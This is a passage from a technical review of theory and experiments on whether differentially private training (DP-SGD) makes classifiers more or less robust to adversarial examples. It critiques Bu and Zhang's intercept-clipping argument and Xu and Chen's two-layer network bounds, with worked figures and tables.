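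Theorem 2 covers too many intercepts because Bu and Zhang dropped a restriction used by Xu and colleagues, who considered only radii below θ because an attacker with γ = θ can move both class centres to zero. In the example, b_γ reaches −0.49 at γ = θ, so any lower intercept requires a larger radius, where equal weights are no longer the best choice. At γ = 1.5, the best classifier with equal weights has an error of 49.8%, compared with 48.8% for one that ignores the second feature. Both are about as bad as giving every example the same label. In this example, the theorem holds for intercepts between −0.49 and 1.09.

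A more basic limitation is that Theorems 2 and 3 do not depend on privacy. They hold for any intercept in the required range, whether it comes from DP-SGD, ordinary training or a guess. A program that always returns b = 0.96 without using the data has a privacy budget of zero, and its classifier is the most robust linear one at γ = 0.1. This example proves that privacy and robustness are compatible, but crediting DP-SGD with the advantage also requires showing that it produces an intercept below b₀. The theorems assume this, and Bu and Zhang support it with a separate, informal argument about clipping.

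### The class-balancing argument

During training, positive examples push the intercept up and negative ones push it down. Bu and Zhang argue that when the intercept is at b_γ in ordinary training, the wide class has the larger total gradient and pushes the intercept up towards b₀. With a small clipping norm, every gradient has the same length, so the two classes balance and the intercept can stay at b_γ.

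Whether the wide class has the larger gradient depends on the training loss, which Bu and Zhang do not name. The natural choice is logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. For an example with margin m (the total for a positive example, or minus the total for a negative one), the gradient with respect to b has length 1/(1 + eᵐ). At b = 0.96, this length averages about 0.08 for the wide class and 0.27 for the narrow class, but the argument depends on the wide class having the larger gradient.

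The reason is that logistic loss still has a substantial gradient on correctly classified examples if their margins are small. At this intercept, the margin is 1.04 at the centre of the narrow class and 2.96 at the centre of the wide class. Ordinary training would therefore move the intercept down, away from b₀, and settle at about 0.19. Because ordinary training also produces an intercept below b₀, such an intercept does not show that training was private.

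Larger fixed weights can reverse the comparison. If all the weights are very large, only misclassified examples have substantial gradients, and at b = 0.96 most of those belong to the wide class. Ordinary training then pushes the boundary up past the clean optimum and stops where both classes have the same error rate, which corresponds to b = 1.2 in the original units. In general, ordinary training need not stop at b₀, because it minimises a training loss rather than the number of errors.

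"Balancing the classes" is ambiguous because it can mean evening out the gradients or the errors. The boundary at 1.2 evens out the errors, giving both classes a clean error of 0.23%, but its average error at γ = 0.1 is 1.05%, nearly twice that at b₀. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) studies a similar mixture of two Gaussians and finds that improving fairness and improving robustness move the boundary in opposite directions. If clipping helps here, it must be by evening out the gradients but not the errors.

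### When every gradient has the same length

If every gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, each positive example pushes the intercept up by the same amount, and each negative example pushes it down by that amount. When the two classes have equal numbers of examples, the pushes cancel at b_γ, as Bu and Zhang say.

The pushes from the two classes also cancel at every other intercept, because each class pushes with the same total force whether the intercept is 1.09, zero or −5. The argument doesn't depend on γ, so it can't be used to identify the best intercept for a particular attack. Training would leave the intercept near its starting value, apart from random drift due to noise and uneven batches. If 55% of the examples were positive, the intercept would keep rising, because the positive class would push with more total force at every intercept.

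In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already described this problem in almost the same model. They trained only the intercept of a logistic regression on two balanced Gaussian classes, with means of 1 and −1 and equal spread, and set C = 0.01. For intercepts between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients cancelled although the true gradient was not zero. They called this interval a "lazy region" and treated it as a defect. To remedy it, they divided each gradient by its length plus a small constant instead of by its length alone, so that shorter gradients stay shorter. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) uses the same example to show that another clipping rule largely avoids the problem.

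Bu is the first author of *Automatic Clipping* and a joint first author of the robustness paper. The robustness paper explains the survival of a robust intercept through training by the same effect that *Automatic Clipping* treats as a failure to learn.

### What a finite clipping norm changes

In practice, some gradients are shorter than C, and clipping leaves those unchanged. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that, in a linear model with a single score and a convex loss, clipping has the same effect as replacing the steep part of each example's loss with a straight line. The new loss is still convex, so training moves toward a minimum of that loss, though not necessarily of the original loss.

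For the intercept model with logistic loss and C = 0.1, the clipped loss is linear for every example with a margin below 2.20. Its minimum is at b ≈ −0.32, compared with 0.19 without clipping. At b = 0.96, clipping reduces the average push on the intercept to 0.10 for the narrow class and 0.055 for the wide one. This makes the pushes more equal, but the narrow class's is still larger, so the intercept keeps falling.

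The next table shows what this does to the error.

| Intercept | How it arises | Clean error | Error at γ = 0.1 | Error at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Lowest clean error | 0.19% | 0.58% | 54.3% |
| 0.19 | Logistic loss, no clipping | 1.3% | 2.0% | 26.5% |
| −0.32 | Logistic loss, C = 0.1 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 23.9% |

Clipping lowers the intercept, as Bu and Zhang's argument requires. But the intercept was already too low for a small attack, so clipping more than doubles the error at γ = 0.1. Clipping reduces the error only at radii above about 0.77, where both trained classifiers misclassify more than a fifth of the examples.

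These figures do not match the simulated private intercept, which was close to 1.00. The simulation may have used a different loss, or its intercept may have started near 1.00 and hardly moved. A smaller clipping norm makes slow movement more likely. At C = 0.01 and b = 0, the two classes' opposing pushes on the intercept cancel to within 0.3%.

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality* also describes a logistic regression problem with gradients no longer than 1, where a clipping norm below 1/4 keeps the training loss well above its minimum however large the dataset is. Without such tight clipping, the gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

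### Noise and fixed weights

Bu and Zhang leave privacy noise out of the clipping argument because it does not change the average gradient. That is reasonable for a single intercept. Their simulation used 10,000 examples, batches of 1,000, 50 epochs (500 steps) and a learning rate of 8. With C = 0.1, σ = 1 and updates averaged over the batch, the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of 8 × 0.1/1,000 × √500 ≈ 0.018.

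The same amount of noise matters far more when it falls on many weights, because an ℓ∞ attack can exploit all of them at once. Suppose a classifier has 3,072 extra weights, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, each containing only noise with standard deviation 0.018. Their absolute values add up to about 44, so an attack with γ = 0.1 can move the score by 4.4, compared with 0.2 in the two-feature model.

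Clean accuracy might not reveal this, as with the black corner pixels earlier. In another experiment, *Evading Curse of Dimensionality* added features that were zero in every record to a dataset of RNA sequences. The number of added features did not affect the accuracy of private logistic regression with Gaussian noise and ε ≈ 5. The experiment did not include attacks.

Bu and Zhang remove this risk from their model by fixing the weights. They set the weights equal, which is optimal for every radius below θ, so training does not have to find them. Hayes and colleagues reached a less favourable result for private adversarial training on linearly separable data. They found that private optimisation adds a term that depends on the number of dimensions, which makes a robust model harder to learn.

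The model differs greatly from real networks, and even from the private linear layer that did so well on CIFAR-10. That layer takes 4,096 features and distinguishes ten classes, so it has 40,960 weights, all of which receive noise, and attacks reach it only through the frozen network. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality* proves that with more than two classes, clipping no longer corresponds to minimising any single loss. The same holds for neural networks with common activation functions.

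Bu and Zhang's analysis refutes the claim that a private classifier must be less robust than an ordinary one, but it does not show that DP-SGD tends to find robust classifiers, even in the two-feature model, or that deep networks trained with DP-SGD are robust.

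## A two-layer network in which privacy noise adds vulnerability

In Bu and Zhang's linear model, the weights are fixed and privacy noise affects only the intercept. Xu and Chen (2026) analysed a small neural network in which noise enters every trained weight, and concluded that the noise makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their mathematics describes a plausible mechanism but does not prove that private training is worse than ordinary training.

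### One feature patch and one noise patch

Each input consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a feature that identifies the class, either the class's common feature or its rare one. The other contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_p, orthogonal to every feature, so it carries no information about the class.

The network has m filters for each class. Each filter takes the dot product of its weights with each patch and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The score for a class is the average of its filters' responses, summed over the two patches. DP-SGD trains only the filters.

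For a feature u, Xu and Chen define the feature-to-noise ratio as

F = ‖u‖₂ / σ_n,

where σ_n is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. With batch size B, this is σC/B. For B = 128, σ = 1.3 and C = 1, σ_n is about 0.01, so a feature of length 4 has a ratio of about 390 and one of length 0.5 has a ratio of about 49.

Their upper bound on the clean loss has three parts. The first is the initial loss, which shrinks exponentially during training. The second is an error from having limited data, which falls as 1/√n for n training examples. The third comes from privacy noise and is proportional to

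m / (aΛF), with Λ = C / (‖u‖₂ + σ_p√d),

where a is the share of the training data that contains the feature. The bound is therefore higher for features that are short or rare.

Raising the clipping norm C at a fixed noise multiplier lowers F but raises Λ by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so the privacy part of the clean-loss bound does not depend on C.

### The bound on loss under attack

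For an attack with ℓ∞ radius γ, Xu and Chen prove that

adversarial loss ≤ clean-loss bound + O([TC/m + √(Td)·σ_n/m + √d·σ₀] · dγ),

where T is the number of training steps and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. The O hides constant factors. The bracket limits the size of the filters' weights and has three parts:

- **Clipped gradients, TC/m.** A clipped gradient has length at most C, so the total movement over T steps is at most proportional to TC.
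- **Privacy noise, √(Td)·σ_n/m.** A noise vector with d coordinates has length of about √d·σ_n, and the total over T steps grows only as √T.
- **Initial weights, √d·σ₀.** The random starting weights are still there at the end of training, unless training removes them.

All three matter to an attacker because a filter's response to a changed input depends on its whole weight vector, however those weights arose.

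The √T growth holds only if σ_n stays fixed. At a fixed privacy budget, the noise per step σ_n must grow as √T, so the noise part of the bound grows in proportion to T, as fast as the gradient part.

The proof also multiplies the first two parts by the learning rate η, which the published theorem omits. With η restored and σ fixed, both parts are proportional to ηC. This fits Bu and Zhang's experiments on pre-trained features, in which the robust private models had a much smaller ηC than the accurate ones. The analysis gives a reason why a lower learning rate could protect a private network, even though the two papers are usually cited on opposite sides.

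### Two explanations for the added vulnerability

Xu and Chen interpret the bound using the two explanations mentioned earlier, that the network learns directions unrelated to the class and that its weight vectors grow longer.

The first is more convincing, because longer weights can also increase the margin. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 along the feature's direction, and noise with standard deviation 0.05 on each of its 100 weights. The average size of the noise on a weight is then about 0.04, so with γ = 0.02, the noise alone lets an attacker shift the filter's response by about 0.02 × 100 × 0.04 = 0.08. The filter's response to a feature equals the feature's length, so this shift is 2% of the response to a feature of length 4 and 16% of the response to a feature of length 0.5.

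Averaging over filters weakens the attack because the attacker must choose one input change for all the filters, while the noise in each filter is independent. The average of 32 independent noise vectors is about 5.7 times shorter than a typical single vector. But the proof adds up the worst case for each filter, as if one change could be the worst for all of them.

### What the bound leaves open

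An upper bound can rise while the actual loss stays the same. Proving that noise adds vulnerability requires a lower bound on the extra loss caused by an attack, which Xu and Chen do not give. They do prove a lower bound on the expected clean loss that rises with the square of the noise. This bound also applies to the loss under attack, which can't be smaller than the clean loss because the attacker may leave the input alone. But it only shows that noise can make the network worse in general.

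They also give no corresponding bound for ordinary SGD. With zero noise, the bound would still include the gradient part and the initial weights, so ordinary training would have a similar bound. Removing the clipping would replace C with the length of the unclipped gradients, which are at least as long as the clipped ones. Ordinary training could therefore have a larger gradient part but no noise part, so either method could have the higher bound.

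At typical settings, the noise part is also much smaller than the gradient part. The ratio of noise to gradient in the published bound is √(d/T)·σ_n/C, which is about 1% with d = 100, T ≈ 70 steps, a batch of 128 and σ = 1.3. However, the division by m appears to be wrong in both parts. The lengths of the noise vectors should be averaged over the filters without dividing by m again, as for the initial weights, and the gradient part should be divided by √m instead of m. With m = 32, these corrections raise the ratio to about 7%.

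Noise may matter more in practice than these percentages suggest. The gradient part assumes that every step has the maximum length and points the same way, but real gradients shrink as the network learns its examples. For an ℓ∞ attack, the proof also multiplies by d where √d would be enough, which makes the bound ten times too large at d = 100.

Another assumption is that the loss on every example is at least some positive constant. This rules out networks that make extremely confident correct predictions, which are one suspected cause of gradient masking.

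### Synthetic data

To test the theory, Xu and Chen trained the network, with 32 filters for each class, on data that follow their model. Each patch contained 100 numbers, and the features differed in length and frequency.

| Class and feature | Feature length | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| First class, common | 4 | 44% |
| First class, rare | 2 | 22% |
| Second class, common | 1.5 | 22% |
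| Second class, rare | 0.5 | 11% |

Clean loss generally rose with the noise, and loss under a PGD attack with radius 0.02 rose for some groups. The gaps in clean loss between groups also widened. The longest feature was also the most common and the shortest was the rarest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feature length on these gaps from the effect of frequency. Because it compares different amounts of noise within DP-SGD, the experiment is a fair test of whether noise matters, but it does not test whether private networks are less robust than ordinary ones.

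### Padded images

In real images, it is hard to say which pixels form the feature, so Xu and Chen treated the object as the feature and the background as noise. To make the object smaller, they padded the image with a border in the background colour and shrank it back to its original size. By their reasoning, more padding lowers the feature-to-noise ratio. They trained a LeNet on MNIST and another convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3 and C = 0.1, and attacked both with PGD at a radius of 4/255. They also tested a vision transformer on padded MNIST images.

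| Network and data | Accuracy | No padding | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Clean | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Robust | 95% | 89% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Transformer, MNIST | Clean | 93% | 93% | 93% | – | 91% |
| Transformer, MNIST | Robust | 78% | 77% | 66% | – | 20% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

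On MNIST with 75% padding, LeNet still recognised 86% of clean images but only 1% of attacked ones. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain such a steep fall. The CIFAR-10 network had almost no robust accuracy to lose, so its results add little.

The lack of non-private results matters here because padding would probably make any network easier to attack. With 75% padding, an MNIST digit is 14 or 7 pixels wide instead of 28, depending on whether the percentage refers to area or width. The digit's ℓ2 length falls from about 9 to between 2 and 5, but the attacker can still change all 784 pixels. The attacker's largest possible change has a length of 0.44, which is 5% of the original digit's length but 10% to 19% of the padded digit's.

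Padding could still be especially harmful to private networks, because an attacker could exploit noisy weights on the black border, as in the earlier example of black corner pixels. Ordinary training has a milder form of this problem, because the border weights may keep their random initial values. Training the same LeNet without privacy at each level of padding would show how much of the fall is due to DP-SGD.

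Architecture also affects robustness. Without padding, LeNet was more robust than the transformer (95% versus 78%), but with 75% padding it was less robust (1% versus 20%). The feature-to-noise ratio can't explain this reversal because it depends on the data and the privacy noise, not on the architecture.

Another experiment varied the number of training images of the digit 5 and kept 3,000 of every other digit. With 100 images of 5, the network classified 71% of clean 5s correctly and 60% under attack. With 3,000, it classified 97% correctly in both cases. This agrees with the prediction for rare classes, but ordinary networks also do worse on classes with few examples.

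A method that Xu and Chen proposed for improving accuracy could test the noise explanation more directly. It freezes the least important weights early in training, which protects them from further noise. On MNIST at ε = 1, this raised LeNet's clean accuracy from 95.11% to 96.71%. If accumulated noise causes vulnerability, freezing should also improve robustness, but Xu and Chen did not report results under attack.

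### Public pre-training when the data differ

Pre-training a network on public data can reduce the number of private training steps and thus the noise. Xu and Chen show that, in their model, this benefit shrinks as the private data differ more from the public data.

The public data have two features, u₁ and u₂, of equal length. The private data have the same features rotated by an angle θ:

u₁′ = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂ and u₂′ = cos θ · u₂ − sin θ · u₁.

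At θ = 0, the pre-trained filters for the first class respond strongly to their own feature, and the other filters do not respond to it. At 45 degrees, both groups respond equally to u₁′, so the network cannot recognise the first class. At 67.5 degrees, the other filters respond more than twice as strongly as the first-class filters. Private training then has to undo part of the pre-training, and the starting loss may be higher than with random weights.

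They tested this by pre-training on upright images and privately fine-tuning on rotated ones. The table shows clean accuracy.

| Network and data | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

ResNet-18 was 21 points more accurate than the smaller network on upright CIFAR-10 images but 12 points less accurate at 67.5 degrees. Because the experiment did not include networks trained privately from scratch on the rotated images, it shows that accuracy falls with rotation but not whether pre-training stops being useful. Neither the theory nor the experiment covers adversarial robustness after pre-training.

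*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) is more optimistic. On three datasets that differed considerably from the public data, models trained privately from scratch were unusable, but privately training a linear layer on public features brought accuracy close to that of non-private models. The paper's theory predicts a benefit even under extreme distribution shifts if the public and private tasks share a low-dimensional representation.

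The two theories are compatible. In Xu and Chen's model, the rotated features lie in the same plane as the original ones, so the pre-trained filters still capture the information needed to tell the classes apart. A new linear layer could use that information, but the second layer of their network is fixed, so training has to change the filters instead. Pre-training may therefore be more useful under a shift when a developer trains a new last layer on frozen features, as Bu and Zhang did.

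That approach does not guarantee robustness either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, studied private fine-tuning on nearly perfect pre-trained features, which cluster tightly by class. They found it less robust to perturbations than ordinary fine-tuning, and suggested normalising the features or reducing their dimension. Reducing the dimension leaves fewer noisy weights, which also fits the idea that noise spread over many weights causes harm.

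### When privacy noise helps learning

Other researchers have used similar two-patch models to study clean accuracy, with mixed results for privacy. In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient descent with privacy noise but no clipping. They used the signal-to-noise ratio S, which compares the feature with the noise in the data rather than the privacy noise. Ordinary training learns the feature if S^q · n is large enough, where q is a constant above 2 that sets the shape of the activation function. Private training also needs S · n · ε to be large enough. When this second condition is the limiting one, halving the privacy budget ε doubles the feature strength the network needs.

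The simulations were consistent with this. At S = 0.6, networks trained privately with ε = 1 or 5 learned the feature much as ordinarily trained networks did. With ε = 0.2, the network memorised more of the noise in the training data, and raising S to 3 restored normal learning.

By contrast, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a case in which privacy noise improves accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, they proved that, under certain conditions, ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 11%, while a private version that stops early has at most 1%. In a simulation with d = 2,000 and very noisy data, the private network reached 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for the ordinary one.

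The benefit depends on the activation function. Shi and colleagues used a smoothed ReLU whose slope is (z/κ)^(q−1) for inputs z between zero and a threshold κ, and 1 above it. With q = 3, a filter whose response is a tenth of the threshold has a slope of 0.01, so it learns the feature a hundred times more slowly than one above the threshold. Privacy noise can push a filter over the threshold, where it learns quickly. Without that push, the network fits its training data by memorising the noise patches.

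Xu and Chen describe their work as covering moderate dimensions and Shi and colleagues' work as covering high dimensions. The activation function is probably just as important as dimension. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so a filter with a weak positive response can start learning without noise.

The simulation's privacy guarantee also appears weak. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula that Shi and colleagues prove gives ε ≈ 10 after ten steps and ε ≈ 42 after a hundred for the settings used at the highest data noise. They say the private network has greater "noise robustness", meaning robustness to random noise in the data. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues tested adversarial examples, so it is unknown whether better feature learning would also improve adversarial robustness.

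### Does private training favour non-robust features?

Xu and Chen write that privacy noise makes networks learn non-robust, class-irrelevant noise. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses the definition of "non-robust features" that is more common in the literature on adversarial examples, which is patterns that help to classify new images but that people cannot see and small changes can destroy. Random noise in the weights does not fit this definition because it does not help with classification.

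The feature-to-noise ratio suggests that private training might reduce a network's use of these fragile but useful patterns. An attacker can erase a pattern with a small change only if the pattern is weak, and privacy noise obscures weak patterns first. Private training would then improve robustness by removing some fragile patterns and reduce it by adding random directions that an attacker can exploit. The balance between these effects could depend on the learning rate and clipping norm. This would fit Bu and Zhang's finding that some private models lost clean accuracy and became more robust, but nobody appears to have measured the two effects separately.

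Transfer attacks could help distinguish vulnerability that comes from useful patterns in the data from vulnerability that comes from random noise in a network's weights. Adversarial examples that exploit the patterns should often fool other networks trained on the same data, while examples that exploit one network's noise should rarely do so. The 2021 transfer results are ambiguous because the PGD examples that transferred well between private networks used a large radius, and Carlini–Wagner examples transfer poorly in general.

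*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) found a trade-off between robustness and privacy against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as one person's face. For 18 networks, either undefended or protected by MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, a regression based mainly on robust accuracy predicted the attacker's success with R² = 0.95.

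An experiment supports a causal link. Training that rewarded non-robust features cut the reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%. The network could still recognise faces, but it relied more on patterns that mean nothing to people and so do not produce recognisable reconstructions.

The study did not test DP-SGD, and there is no basis for extending these results to it. The trade-off did not even hold for the study's four other defences, which work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. Differential privacy also has a different aim, and it does not prevent a network from learning what a class looks like if many records share that appearance.

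### How both theories can be correct

Bu and Zhang's favourable result concerns noise in an intercept, which moves the decision boundary without making the score more sensitive to changes in the input. Xu and Chen's unfavourable result concerns noise in the weights, which can increase that sensitivity.

Bu and Zhang trained only the intercept, so their model leaves out this source of vulnerability. Xu and Chen trained the weights of a model with no intercept, so it leaves out the benefit of moving the boundary away from the class that is easier to attack.

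A classifier that trains both could show both effects. In the earlier two-feature example, moving the intercept from 1.09 to 0.96 removed about a quarter of the errors at γ = 0.1. If the classifier also had inputs that are normally zero, each with a weight containing only noise of standard deviation 0.018, as estimated earlier, a little over 40 of them would give an attacker enough extra influence to cancel that improvement.
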